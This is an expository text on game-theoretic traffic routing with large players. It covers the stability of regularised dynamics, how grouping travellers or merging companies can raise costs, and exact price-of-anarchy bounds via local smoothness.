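In every game whose costs satisfy the curvature condition from the uniqueness theorem, the regularised dynamics have a single rest point for every $\eta$ and converge to it from any starting position. The proof tracks how much the players could save in total, with the extra term included, by jumping straight to their targets at current prices. Moving towards the targets reduces these savings. Prices also change as players move, but the condition ensures that, taken over all players and resources, prices do not fall where players add traffic relative to where they remove it, so price changes cannot create new savings. Under the same condition, the original dynamics, without the extra term, approach the set of Nash equilibria.

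The condition is also necessary, in the same sense as for uniqueness. For any cost function that fails it, some game whose costs are rescaled and shifted copies of that function has a rest point from which players move away after a small disturbance. Harks shows that this holds even if only directed networks without cycles are allowed. The second condition for uniqueness, that a lone player's marginal cost strictly increases, is not needed for stability. When it fails, a game may have many Nash equilibria, but the regularised dynamics still settle.

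### Three players who drift away

With three players and polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients, degree 6 is the lowest at which instability can occur, the same threshold as for multiple equilibria. Harks's example has three resources, each with the cost $0.822 + x^6/6$, and $\eta = 0.03$. Each player has 0.98 on its own resource and 0.01 on each of the other two, so every load is 1. A player can change its split only by taking an amount $\theta \le 0.005$ off its own resource and adding $\theta$ to each of the others, or by doing the reverse.

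This is a rest point. Now suppose that all three players shift by the same small $\theta$. Each resource loses $\theta$ from its main user and gains $2\theta$ from the others, so its load rises to $1 + \theta$. The net marginal cost of shifting further is

$$c(1+\theta) - (0.96 - 3\theta)\,c'(1+\theta),$$

where $c$ is the cost function. At a load of 1 the slope of $c$ is 1, and the slope itself rises at the rate 5. The first term therefore increases by $\theta$ and the change in the players' own loads adds $3\theta$, but the steeper slope subtracts $0.96 \times 5\theta = 4.8\theta$. Overall, shifting has become cheaper by $0.8\theta$. The shifts reinforce one another for the same reason as the detours in the network with three equilibria.

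The regularising term opposes the shift by $3\eta = 0.09$ per unit, so each player's new target is $0.8\theta/0.09 \approx 8.9\theta$. Players move towards the target at a rate equal to their distance from it, so $\theta$ grows at a rate of about $7.9\theta$ and doubles roughly every 0.09 units of time until it reaches the limit of 0.005. An initial shift in the other direction takes the players to the opposite limit. Only a shift that all three players share grows in this way. If one player shifts by $\theta$ and another by $-\theta$, the load falls by $2\theta$ on the first player's own resource and rises by $2\theta$ on the second's. The first player then moves traffic back to its own resource, which now costs less, and the second moves traffic back off its own, which now costs more, so the disturbance dies out.

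### Stability on parallel links

On parallel links, a shift cannot grow in this way near a rest point where every player uses every link. Harks proves that after any small disturbance, the regularised dynamics return to such a point at an exponential rate. He assumes only that each resource's total cost $x\,c_e(x)$ is convex, as is usual, and does not need the curvature condition.

The reason is that the total loads can be followed separately from the players' shares. Adding the players' marginal costs on a link gives $n\,c_e(x_e) + x_e\,c_e'(x_e)$, which depends only on the total load and does not fall as that load rises, so the dynamics remove a disturbance to the totals. Once the totals have recovered, each player's marginal cost on a link rises with its own load at the rate $c_e'(x_e)$, so differences in how the players share the link also shrink. The totals do not separate this way in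 the game with three resources, because a player's shift there changes the sum of its own loads, which on parallel links always equals its demand.

The theorem covers only starting points near the rest point. Even on two parallel links, the test sum used in the global proof can be negative, so that proof does not show that players who start far away will reach the rest point. The theorem also excludes rest points at which some player leaves a link unused. These are common when players differ in size.

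## When grouping travellers under one controller raises costs

When groups of travellers have different endpoints, putting one group under a single controller can raise both that group's cost and the social cost, even though the controller, unlike a lone driver, takes account of the delay that its vehicles cause one another. In Pigou's network, by contrast, a company that controls part of the traffic lowers everyone's cost, including that of its own drivers.

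### A controller who makes room for others

Cominetti and colleagues prove this with a network of three links and two origin-destination pairs, each with a demand of 1. The left pair's travellers can use a private link with constant cost 1.9 or a shared link whose cost equals its load. The right pair's travellers can use the shared link or a private link with constant cost 2.8.

If all travellers are negligibly small, everyone in the right pair takes the shared link, and 0.9 units from the left pair join them. The shared link then costs 1.9, the same as the left pair's private link, so every traveller's cost is 1.9 and the social cost is 3.8.

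Now let one controller route the right pair's traffic, while the left pair's travellers still choose for themselves. At the equilibrium the controller sends 0.9 by the shared link and 0.1 by its private link, and the entire left pair uses the shared link. The load there is again 1.9. The controller's marginal cost on the shared link is $1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8$, exactly the cost of its private link, so it has no reason to change anything. But its group now pays

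$$0.9 \times 1.9 + 0.1 \times 2.8 = 1.99,$$

which is more than the 1.9 its members paid without a controller. The left pair still pays 1.9, and the social cost is 3.89.

At the Wardrop equilibrium, the controller's marginal cost on the shared link is $1.9 + 1 = 2.9$. This is above 2.8, so the controller can lower its cost by withdrawing some traffic. If the left pair keeps 0.9 on the link, the controller's best choice is to send 0.95, which lowers its cost from 1.9 to 1.8975. But the shared link now costs only 1.85, so another 0.05 of the left pair's traffic moves in and brings the link's cost back to 1.9. This raises the controller's cost to 1.945, more than before it withdrew. Its marginal cost on the shared link is now 2.85, which is still above 2.8, so it withdraws more traffic and the left pair again replaces it. Each round halves the remaining distance to the new equilibrium.

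The social cost rises because the controller moves the traffic with the higher-cost alternative off the shared link. At the social optimum, which costs 2.9, the right pair has the shared link to itself and the whole left pair takes its private link, the lower-cost of the two alternatives. The controller instead moves 0.1 units of the right pair's traffic to its alternative, which costs 2.8, and 0.1 units of the left pair's traffic, whose alternative costs 1.9, take their place on the shared link. This raises the social cost by $0.1 \times (2.8 - 1.9) = 0.09$.

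The controller cannot reach a cost of 1.9 at equilibrium by imitating the small travellers and sending everything by the shared link. Cominetti and colleagues explain that each player's choice at a Nash equilibrium must be a best reply to what the others are actually doing, and sending the full unit is not a best reply to 0.9 from the left pair. The controller would have to commit first and let the left pair respond, like the network manager described earlier who routes part of the traffic to steer the rest. With that power it would send the full unit, since any smaller amount would cost it more once the left pair had adjusted.

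It also matters which group has the controller. If the left pair has one, the controller halves that pair's traffic on the shared link, from 0.9 to 0.45. All of the right pair's traffic already uses that link, so none is left to replace what was withdrawn, and both pairs' costs fall.

| Pair with a controller | Left pair's load on shared link | Right pair's load on shared link | Left pair's cost | Right pair's cost | Social cost |
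|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Right only | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 3.89 |
| Left only, or both | 0.45 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 3.15 |
| Social optimum | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 2.9 |

Grouping can raise costs even when the outsiders who fill the space are not negligible. Suppose $n$ equal players share the left pair's demand. With up to eight of them, the shared link carries little enough of their traffic that a controller for the right pair keeps all its own traffic there, and grouping changes nothing. With nine or more, grouping raises the right pair's cost.

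### How large the loss can be

The price of collusion is the ratio of the social cost at the worst equilibrium after travellers have formed groups to the social cost at the Wardrop equilibrium. According to *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015), Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler first defined it in *The effect of collusion in congestion games* (2006). In the example it is $3.89/3.8$, or about 1.02.

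Other numbers in the same network give a much larger ratio. Let the shared link cost $x^b$, pick a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and let the private links cost

$$\alpha = (1+r)^b \quad\text{on the left,} \qquad \beta = \alpha\left(1 + \frac{br}{1+r}\right) \quad\text{on the right.}$$

Without a controller everyone pays $\alpha$. With one, the right pair sends only $r$ by the shared link, the left pair fills it up, and the price of collusion is

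$$1 + \frac{b\,r(1-r)}{2(1+r)}.$$

The original example has $b = 1$ and $r = 0.9$. The ratio is largest at $r = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$, where it is about $1 + 0.086\,b$. A controller can therefore raise the social cost by almost 9 percent when costs are straight lines and by 34 percent when the shared link's cost grows with the fourth power of its load. The controlled group bears the entire increase, so its own cost rises by 17 and 69 percent, respectively. Since $b$ can be arbitrarily large, no single number bounds the price of collusion for all cost functions.

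The controller might be a navigation service for drivers. Cominetti and colleagues conclude that a driver who joins such a service may do worse than one who independently chooses the quickest route, but they expect this to happen very rarely. They constructed their networks to produce the effect, and they expect guidance to shorten delays on real roads.

### A group that gains at another's expense

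In the example above, the group harms itself. Cominetti and colleagues also give an example, based on Stefano Catoni and Stefano Pallottino's 1991 work on traffic paradoxes, in which one group gains and the other loses more than the first gains. Pair 1 has 2 units to send and can use links 1 and 2. Pair 2 has 3 units and can use links 2 and 3. Links 1 and 2 cost $x$ per unit, and link 3 costs $2x$.

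At the Wardrop equilibrium, pair 1 uses only link 1, while pair 2 sends 2 units on link 2 and 1 unit on link 3. Every link costs 2, so the social cost is 10. This equilibrium is also the social optimum, as it always is when every link's cost is proportional to its load.

Now give each pair its own controller. Controller 1 has 2 units on link 1, so its marginal cost there is $2 + 2 = 4$. On link 2 it has no traffic to slow down, and its marginal cost is just 2. It therefore moves traffic onto link 2 and ignores the delay this causes pair 2. Controller 2 would have been content with the Wardrop routing, because its marginal cost was 4 on both of its links, but it now has to retreat towards link 3. If $a$ is controller 1's load on link 1 and $b$ is controller 2's load on link 2, the equilibrium conditions are

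$$2a = 4 - 2a + b, \qquad 2 - a + 2b = 4(3 - b),$$

which give $a = 34/23 \approx 1.48$ and $b = 44/23 \approx 1.91$. The load on link 2 rises from 2 to about 2.43.

| Pairs with a controller | Pair 1's total cost | Pair 2's total cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Pair 2 only | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Pair 1 only | 3.40 | 7.09 | 10.50 |
| Both | 3.46 | 7.02 | 10.48 |

With two controllers, pair 1's cost falls by 0.54, or 14 percent, and pair 2's rises by 1.02, or 17 percent. Controller 1 causes all of that rise, and controller 2 can reverse only a little of it by controlling its own traffic. As described earlier, players with costs of this kind reproduce the Wardrop loads when they all have the same endpoints, but these two pairs share only one link.

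### Common endpoints

Both examples need two origin-destination pairs. Cominetti and colleagues showed that when all players have the same endpoints and equal demands, dividing the total demand among more players never lowers the social cost. Grouping travellers into such players therefore cannot lead to a higher social cost than the Wardrop equilibrium on any network.

On parallel links, Hayrapetyan and colleagues proved that groups never raise the social cost, whatever the players' sizes. Wan proved, for convex and strictly increasing costs, that every group and every remaining individual has a lower cost than at the Wardrop equilibrium. A short argument shows why nobody's cost can be higher. Let $w_e$ be the Wardrop load on link $e$ and $W$ the cost that everyone has at the Wardrop equilibrium. Take a player $i$ with demand $d_i$ at an equilibrium with groups. The other players' loads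 add up to the total demand minus $d_i$, so the links where they fall short of $w_e$ have room for at least $d_i$ in total. Player $i$ could put its whole demand there without pushing any link above its Wardrop load, and its cost would then be at most $W$ per unit. Its equilibrium split is at least as good, so its equilibrium cost is also at most $W$ per unit.

The same argument shows what goes wrong with two pairs. When a controller routes the right pair's traffic, the left pair has 1 unit on the shared link at equilibrium. That leaves room for 0.9 more before the link reaches its Wardrop load of 1.9. The remaining 0.1 of room is on the left pair's private link, which the right pair cannot use.

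Wan also compares groups of different sizes. If there is only one group, a larger group lowers the social cost, its own average cost and the cost to individuals outside it. In Pigou's network with a group of size $T$, for instance, the social cost is $1 - T/2 + T^2/4$, which falls from 1 to $3/4$ as $T$ grows from 0 to 1. If some members leave a group, costs rise for the individuals who were already outside it.

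### Series-parallel networks

Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (2010), extended the result on social cost to series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination, for all nondecreasing convex cost functions. They begin with straight-line costs and players of equal size, for whom the result is already known, and then move demand from smaller players to larger ones until each has its target demand. For target demands of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, all three players start with 1/3. The third player first gives 1/12 to each of the others, and then the second gives 1/12 to the first. In Pigou's network, the social cost falls from 0.8125 to about 0.799 during the first transfer and stays there during the second.

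Bhaskar and colleagues show that no transfer raises the social cost by using the ordering by size: on a series-parallel network, a larger player uses every link that a smaller one uses. Suppose that a larger player receives a little more demand and adds $\Delta_e$ to its load on link $e$, whose cost has slope $q_e$. Its marginal cost on that link rises by $2q_e\Delta_e$, and a smaller player's rises by $q_e\Delta_e$. The larger player divides the extra traffic so that its marginal cost rises equally on all its routes. The smaller player's marginal cost then also rises equally on all the routes it uses, so it has no reason to move. Players who have already reached their final size therefore keep the same loads while the others trade demand. Bhaskar and colleagues can then compare the two sides of a transfer, and they find that the social cost rises no faster with a larger player's demand than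 with a smaller player's.

For curved costs, the proof replaces each cost function with its tangent at the atomic equilibrium load. Atomic players respond only to the level and slope of the costs at that load, so the equilibrium and its social cost stay the same. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the replacement can only lower link costs. Milchtaich had shown that lowering link costs on a series-parallel network cannot raise the social cost of the Wardrop equilibrium. The social cost with atomic players is therefore no higher than with small travellers under the tangent costs, which is in turn no higher than with small travellers under the original costs.

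The argument about spare room gives a quicker proof and a stronger result. Another lemma of Bhaskar and colleagues, which they use to bound the price of anarchy, implies that on a series-parallel network a player can always route its whole demand so that no link it uses exceeds its Wardrop load. Every link it uses then carries traffic at the Wardrop equilibrium, and any route made of these links costs $W$ there. So no player's cost per unit exceeds $W$, whatever its size, and the costs need not be convex.

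The lemma can fail on the four-node network with a cross link, because the other players may leave room on links that do not join up into a route. The transfer argument can fail there too, as Bhaskar and colleagues show with two players who together route one unit of traffic. The links from $s$ to $u$ and from $v$ to $t$ cost $7x$, those from $u$ to $t$ and from $s$ to $v$ cost $6 + 2x$, and the cross link from $u$ to $v$ costs $2 + x$. If the total load on the cross link is $z$, the social cost at equilibrium is $10.5 + z + 5.5z^2$, which is lowest when the cross link is empty.

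| Demands | Load on cross link | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.030 | 10.54 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.091 | 10.64 |
| Negligible travellers | 0.273 | 11.18 |

The route over the cross link uses both steep links. The player with 0.8 avoids it because that player has a lot of traffic on those links, but the player with 0.2 has little traffic there to slow down and uses the route freely. Concentrating the demand in this way raises the social cost. Both pairs of players still do better than negligible travellers would, so the example invalidates the method of proof but not the conclusion.

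### Mergers between large players

All these guarantees compare groups with a population of small travellers, so they don't cover mergers between companies that are already large. In *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (2011), Huang found that such a merger can raise the social cost even on three parallel links. The links have per-unit costs of $5000 + 20x$, $500 + x^2$ and $x^{11}$, where $x$ is the flow on the link, and three companies have 200, 20.9 and 0.1 units to send. When the two smaller companies merge, the social cost rises by about 6, from 1,558,627 to 1,558,633.

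The increase is tiny, but the merging companies' joint cost rises by more, from about 100,706 to 100,925, while the largest company's cost falls. The cause is the same as in the network with two pairs. Before the merger, the smallest company sends everything by the third link, whose cost starts low but rises extremely steeply with load, and ignores the delay it causes the middle company. The merged company takes this delay into account and cuts its load there from 0.818 to 0.756. The largest company then raises its load on the link from 1.127 to 1.181, replacing most of the load the merged company removed.

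Huang's other example uses the four-node network with straight-line costs. One company controls 2.4 units of traffic and six others control 0.1 each. If the six small companies form two groups of three, the social cost rises from 75.09 to 75.12, and costs rise slightly for both the small companies and the large one.

Mergers cannot raise the social cost if all cost functions are straight lines and the network is well-designed. Huang's method also computes exact equilibria under these two conditions. Huang proves more generally that the social cost in such a network cannot rise when demand becomes more concentrated, meaning that for every k, the k largest players together control at least as much demand as before. Every merger concentrates demand in this sense. The proof builds up the equilibria for the two distributions of demand side by side as total traffic grows from zero. When demand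 is more concentrated, players spread onto additional routes at least as early, so the social cost grows no faster.

Both conditions are needed, because the three parallel links are well-designed but have curved costs, and the four-node network has straight-line costs but is not well-designed. Huang left open whether groups of unequal size can ever do worse than the Wardrop equilibrium in networks with a single origin and destination.

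## How far equilibria fall short of the social optimum

In most of the examples so far, grouping travellers changed the social cost by a few percent. The price of anarchy instead compares the social cost at equilibrium with the optimal social cost, in the worst case for a given class of cost functions.

### The benchmark with negligible travellers

The bounds for large players build on a short proof for Wardrop's travellers. Let $w$ be a Wardrop equilibrium and $y$ any other flow for the same demands, such as the optimum. Wardrop's inequality gives

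$$C(w) \le \sum_e y_e\,c_e(w_e) = C(y) + \sum_e y_e\bigl(c_e(w_e) - c_e(y_e)\bigr).$$

Suppose some number $\beta < 1$ satisfies $y\,(c_e(w) - c_e(y)) \le \beta\, w\,c_e(w)$ for every link and all loads $w$ and $y$. Then $C(w) \le C(y) + \beta\,C(w)$, so $C(w)$ is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times $C(y)$.

For a straight-line cost $qx + r$, the left-hand side is $q\,y(w - y)$. This is at most $q w^2/4$, which is at most a quarter of $w\,c(w)$. So $\beta = 1/4$, and the price of anarchy is at most $4/3$, the ratio in Pigou's example. For polynomials of degree at most $b$ with nonnegative coefficients, $\beta$ is the largest value of $u(1 - u^b)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, where $u$ stands for $y/w$. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the resulting price of anarchy as

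$$\frac{3\sqrt3}{3\sqrt3 - 2} \approx 1.63 \quad\text{for } b = 2, \qquad \frac{4\sqrt[3]{4}}{4\sqrt[3]{4} - 3} \approx 1.90 \quad\text{for } b = 3.$$

Roughgarden describes a version of Pigou's network that reaches these values. If link 1 has cost $x^b$, everyone still takes it and incurs a cost of 1, while a controller would send only the fraction $(b+1)^{-1/b}$ of the traffic along it. For $b = 4$ this fraction is 67 percent, and the social cost falls from 1 to 0.465, a ratio of 2.15. The price of anarchy grows roughly like $b/\ln b$ and is only about 3.5 for degree 10.

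### A claim that failed

For a few years, researchers mistakenly thought they had proved that large players do no worse than negligible travellers, as one might expect, since large players take account of part of the delay they cause. In 2002, Roughgarden and Éva Tardos extended one of their theorems on negligible travellers to large players, using a condition that they believed characterised the players' equilibrium. José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses used the same condition in 2005, and that year they and Roughgarden independently claimed that the price of anarchy for players who can split their traffic never exceeds the value for negligible travellers.

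The condition was incorrect, and the claim fails on the three-link network discussed above, where the equilibrium with one controller costs 1.341 times as much as the optimum, just over $4/3$. Cominetti and colleagues, including Correa and Stier-Moses, published this example along with the first valid upper bounds. Correa and Stier-Moses thus helped correct their own earlier result.

Other costs on the same network give larger ratios. If the shared link still costs $x$ and the private links cost about 1.83 and 2.66, the ratio is $7 - 4\sqrt2 \approx 1.343$. With a shared link that costs $x^b$, Cominetti and colleagues obtained ratios of 1.67, 1.981 and 2.287 for $b = 2$, 3 and 4. Their ratios grow at least in proportion to $b$, faster than $b/\ln b$ by a factor of $\ln b$. One of the two pairs in these examples consists of negligible travellers, but finitely many players can also produce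 large ratios. With straight-line costs, the ratio stays above $4/3$ when 94 equal players replace the negligible travellers.

### The first valid upper bound

The upper bound uses the same steps as the proof for negligible travellers, with the players' variational inequality in place of Wardrop's. Let $x$ be an equilibrium and $y$ the optimum, with its traffic assigned to the players who send it. Adding up the players' inequalities and moving the squares of their own loads to the right gives

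$$C(x) \le \sum_e \Bigl( y_e\,c_e(x_e) + c_e'(x_e)\sum_i x_{i,e}\,(y_{i,e} - x_{i,e}) \Bigr).$$

The second term, which is new, is positive on a link where the players who have the most traffic at the equilibrium would have more at the optimum. Those players keep some traffic off the link to reduce congestion for the rest of their own, and other traffic may have replaced it. For a given optimal load $y$ on the link, the inner sum is largest when all of $y$ belongs to one player, that player has $y/2$ there at the equilibrium, and the rest of the equilibrium load comes from players with very little each. The sum is then $y^2/4$.

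Cominetti and colleagues therefore need a $\beta$ for which

$$y\,\bigl(c_e(x) - c_e(y)\bigr) + \tfrac14\,y^2\,c_e'(x) \;\le\; \beta\,x\,c_e(x),$$

and the price of anarchy is again at most $1/(1-\beta)$. For polynomials of degree at most $b$, $\beta$ is the largest value of $u(1 - u^b) + b u^2/4$ for $u$ between 0 and 1. With straight lines this is $u - 3u^2/4$, which is largest at $u = 2/3$, where it equals $1/3$. The bound is then $3/2$. For degree 2 it is 2.564 (one passage of the paper misprints this as 2.464), and for degree 3 it is 7.826. At $u = 1$ the expression equals $b/4$, so from degree 4 onwards $\beta$ is at least 1 and the method gives no bound at all.

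Limiting how much the slope of each cost function varies also bounds the price of anarchy. If each function's largest slope is at most twice its smallest, the price of anarchy is at most 3.

### Few players, equal players and concentrated markets

The worst case above needs a crowd of players with negligible loads on the link. If there are only $n$ players, their loads cannot all be negligible, and the sum of squares subtracts more. For straight-line costs, Cominetti and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is then at most

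$$\frac{3n+1}{2n+2}.$$

This bound is 1 for one player, $7/6$ for two and $4/3$ for five, and it approaches $3/2$ as $n$ grows. For straight-line costs, the potential gives a weaker bound that is quicker to derive. The social cost of any flow is at least its potential and at most $2n/(n+1)$ times its potential. Since the equilibrium minimises the potential, its social cost is at most $2n/(n+1)$ times the optimum. For two players this gives $4/3$, compared with $7/6$ from the first bound.

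If all players have the same origin and destination, their shares of the market matter as well. Economists measure concentration by the Herfindahl index $H$, the sum of the squares of the players' shares of total demand, which the US Federal Trade Commission uses to evaluate mergers. It equals $1/n$ for $n$ equal players and 1 for a monopoly. With common endpoints, we can divide the optimal traffic among the players in any way that respects their demands. If each player gets its market share $s_i$ of every link's load, the inner sum is at most $\sum_i s_i^2 y^2/4 = H y^2/4$. For straight-line costs the bound becomes

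$$\frac{4 - H}{3 - H}.$$

With affine costs, the price of anarchy is $4/3$ when no player controls a noticeable share of the demand, and it remains close to $4/3$ when there are many medium-sized players. The bound also holds for several origin-destination pairs if each player has the same share of the demand in all of them.

The formula gives a loose bound in concentrated markets. It rises to $3/2$ as $H$ approaches 1, although a monopolist reaches the optimum. In the earlier example on Pigou's network with demands of 3/4 and 1/4, $H$ is 0.625 and the bound is 1.42, but the true ratio is 1.02. Bhaskar and colleagues showed that on series-parallel networks, such as Pigou's, players of any size with common endpoints do no worse than negligible travellers, so the benchmark values apply to them too.

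When the players are equal as well, Cominetti and colleagues have an exact answer for straight-line costs:

$$\frac{4n^2}{(n+1)(3n-1)}.$$

Equilibria can be worse than the social optimum even on two parallel links. Let $n$ players route one unit each, and let the cost per unit be 1 on link 1 and $x/(n+1)$ on link 2, where $x$ is the total flow on link 2. When everyone uses link 2, each player's marginal cost there is $n/(n+1) + 1/(n+1) = 1$, the same as on link 1, so no player gains by moving flow. The social cost is then $n^2/(n+1)$, while the optimum puts $(n+1)/2$ units on link 2 and costs $(3n-1)/4$. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is $16/15$ for two players, $9/8$ for three and about 1.25 for ten.

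### Local smoothness

The method of the first proof caused both the gap between 1.981 and 7.826 for cubic costs and the missing bound for degree 4. That proof fixes the coefficient of the optimal cost $C(y)$ at 1. Cominetti and colleagues report that Harks improved the bounds for nonlinear polynomials in 2008 by letting this coefficient vary. Roughgarden and Schoppmann turned the idea into a general method in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games* (2015) and proved that its bounds are the best possible.

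A game is locally smooth with constants $\lambda > 0$ and $\nu < 1$ if

$$\sum_i \Bigl( C_i(x) + \sum_e \mu_{i,e}(x)\,(y_{i,e} - x_{i,e}) \Bigr) \;\le\; \lambda\,C(y) + \nu\,C(x)$$

for the optimum $y$ and every combination of splits $x$, whether or not $x$ is an equilibrium. The left-hand side estimates what the players would pay if each switched alone from $x$ to its part of $y$, at prices frozen at the current marginal costs. At an equilibrium, no switch looks profitable at frozen prices, so the left-hand side is at least $C(x)$. Hence $C(x) \le \lambda C(y) + \nu C(x)$, and the price of anarchy is at most $\lambda/(1-\nu)$.

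Roughgarden's earlier notion of smoothness uses each player's actual cost after the switch instead of the estimate. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the actual cost is never lower than the estimate, which makes the earlier condition harder to satisfy. For straight-line costs, applying it link by link gives only a bound of 2.618.

Nguyen (2017), in *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality*, states the local condition for a single cost function:

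$$y\,c(x) + c'(x)\sum_i x_i\,(y_i - x_i) \;\le\; \lambda\,y\,c(y) + \nu\,x\,c(x),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the players' loads at the two outcomes. If it holds for every link, adding up the links gives local smoothness for the whole game.

### The exact values for polynomials

For the cost $x^b$, the worst arrangement of the players is the same as before, and dividing by $x^{b+1}$ leaves

$$u + \tfrac{b}{4}\,u^2 \;\le\; \lambda\,u^{b+1} + \nu \qquad \text{for all } u \ge 0.$$

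The left-hand side equals 1 at $u_0 = 2/(1 + \sqrt{b+1})$. At this point the inequality becomes $1 - \nu \le \lambda\,u_0^{b+1}$, so whatever constants we choose, $\lambda/(1-\nu)$ is at least

$$u_0^{-(b+1)} = \left(\frac{1+\sqrt{b+1}}{2}\right)^{b+1}.$$

For every degree 2 or higher, some pair of constants attains this value and also works for all lower powers. For cubic costs, the pair is $\lambda = 27/16$ and $\nu = 2/3$, which gives $81/16 \approx 5.06$.

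Degree 1 is an exception. The formula gives 1.457, which is correct when every cost is proportional to the load, but straight-line costs may also include a constant term. A link with constant cost $r$ requires $y r \le \lambda y r + \nu x r$ even when $y$ is much larger than $x$, so $\lambda$ cannot be less than 1. The best choice is then $\lambda = 1$ and $\nu = 1/3$, which gives $3/2$, matching the 2009 bound.

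| Highest degree | Negligible travellers | Large players: lower bound, 2009 | Large players: upper bound, 2009 | Large players: exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.343 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.564 | 2.549 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.981 | 7.826 | 5.063 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.287 | none | 11.09 |

Roughgarden and Schoppmann prove that their bound is exact for every class of cost functions that satisfies mild technical conditions. Nguyen explains that it is enough for the class to contain every rescaled copy $\alpha\,c(\gamma x)$ of each function $c$ in it, with $\alpha, \gamma > 0$, as these classes of polynomials do. For degree 10, the formula gives a ratio of about 4,700, compared with 3.5 for negligible travellers. The low ratios that made selfish routing look fairly harmless therefore hold for large players only if costs do not rise too steeply.

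### How large players reach the worst case

A small family of games shows where so much waste comes from. Each of $n$ players owns one resource, and every resource costs $x^3$ per unit of traffic at load $x$. A player can send traffic through its own resource or through any two of the others. Suppose there are three players with 5/6 of a unit each, and each sends 2/3 through its own resource and 1/6 on the detour through both of the others. Every resource then has a load of $2/3 + 2 \times 1/6 = 1$, so its cost is 1 and the slope of its cost is 3. A player's marginal cost is $1 + 3 \times 2/3 = 3$ on its own resource and $2 \times (1 + 3 \times 1/6) = 3$ on the detour, so this is an equilibrium. The social cost is 3.

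The social cost is lowest when all players stay on their own resources. Every load is then 5/6, and the social cost is $3 \times (5/6)^4 \approx 1.45$. The equilibrium has a social cost 2.07 times as high. Negligible travellers would reach the optimum on their own, because a detour has twice the cost of the direct resource. Large players take detours to reduce congestion for the rest of their own traffic, as in Harks's network with three equilibria, and these detours add load to the other players' resources.

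With more players, each player can spread its detours more thinly, so it has less of its own traffic to slow down on each detour. For each $n$, we can choose the demand so that every equilibrium load is again 1.

| Players | Demand of each | Share of it on detours | Equilibrium cost / optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.833 | 20% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.727 | 38% | 3.57 |
| 100 | 0.673 | 49% | 4.87 |
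| Limit | 0.667 | 50% | 5.06 |

In the limit, the ratio equals the bound for cubic costs. By the curvature condition that Harks proved in July 2026, games with cubic costs like these have only one equilibrium for any number of players, so the players could not have settled on a better one.

In a variant with affine costs, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost approaches $3/2$ as the number of players grows. Each player has $5/6$ of a unit to send and owns three resources, each with cost $x$ at load $x$. A player can send flow through all three of its own resources together, through any four resources owned by others, or through a private resource with constant cost 4. With many players, it is nearly an equilibrium for each to send $1/3$ through its own three resources and $1/2$ through sets of four others, spread evenly. Every shared resource then has load 1, and the marginal cost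 is $3(1 + 1/3) = 4$ on a player's own three resources, about 4 on the sets of four, and 4 on the unused private resource. The cost per player is 3. If each player instead sent $2/3$ through its own three resources and $1/6$ through the private one, the cost per player would be $3 \times (2/3)^2 + 4/6 = 2$.

### Players who follow a mediator

The bound also covers correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of splits at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can lower its expected cost by departing from its recommended split. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator always draws the same combination.

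Local smoothness extends to this setting because it only uses small deviations. A player can always move slightly from the split $x_i$ that the mediator recommends towards $y_i$, its part of the optimum. Since this does not lower the player's expected cost, the expected value of $\sum_e \mu_{i,e}(x)(y_{i,e} - x_{i,e})$ is at least zero. Taking expected values in the smoothness inequality then gives the same bound $\lambda/(1-\nu)$ on the ratio of the expected social cost to the optimal cost.

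A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a correlated equilibrium. Each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, and its only alternative is to commit to one fixed split. Suppose two players with half a unit each share Pigou's network. The mediator tosses a coin to choose one player, tells that player to send all its traffic by link 1, and tells the other to send only 1/6 that way. The load on link 1 is always 2/3, and each player's expected cost is $7/18$. A player who commits to sending $a$ by link 1 faces an average load of 1/3 from the other, and its expected cost $a(a + 1/3) + 1/2 - a$ is never lower than $7/18$, so neither player gains by opting out in advance. But a player told to send everything by link 1 would rather send 5/12 there, so this is not a correlated equilibrium.

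Roughgarden and Schoppmann left open whether their bound holds for coarse correlated equilibria. Nguyen states that it does and derives it by linear programming duality, which gives a lower limit on the optimal cost from a solution to a companion problem. The proof equates a player's demand times its expected marginal cost with the expected value of its loads times their marginal costs. These differ in the coin-tossing example, where the first is $1/2$ and the second is $1/2 + 1/36$, because the player's marginal cost on link 1 is high exactly when its load there is high. The proof therefore does not establish the result, though the result may be true.

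Raimondo (2019), in *Pathwise Smooth Splittable Congestion Games and Inefficiency*, put local smoothness and Roughgarden's original smoothness into one framework. The smoothness condition uses the average of each player's marginal costs along a path that starts at the player's current split. A path that never leaves the starting point gives local smoothness. A path that runs straight to the alternative split gives Roughgarden's notion, because the average is then exactly the cost of switching. Paths in between give further conditions, each with a bound of the form $\lambda/(1-\nu)$ when a suitable equilibrium condition holds.

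Researchers have also applied local smoothness to opinion formation, where people choose which opinion to express and are penalized for departing from their own beliefs or their neighbours' opinions. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) uses it there because it sometimes gives tighter bounds than ordinary smoothness.

*On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) studies how efficiency changes as one coordinated fleet grows among independent drivers on a network with a single origin and destination. Under conditions that make the equilibrium unique, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is a Lipschitz continuous function of the fleet's share of the traffic, so the ratio changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in share. In Pigou's network, the ratio falls from 1.33 without a fleet to 1.08 when the fleet controls half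 of the traffic.

### Doubling the demand

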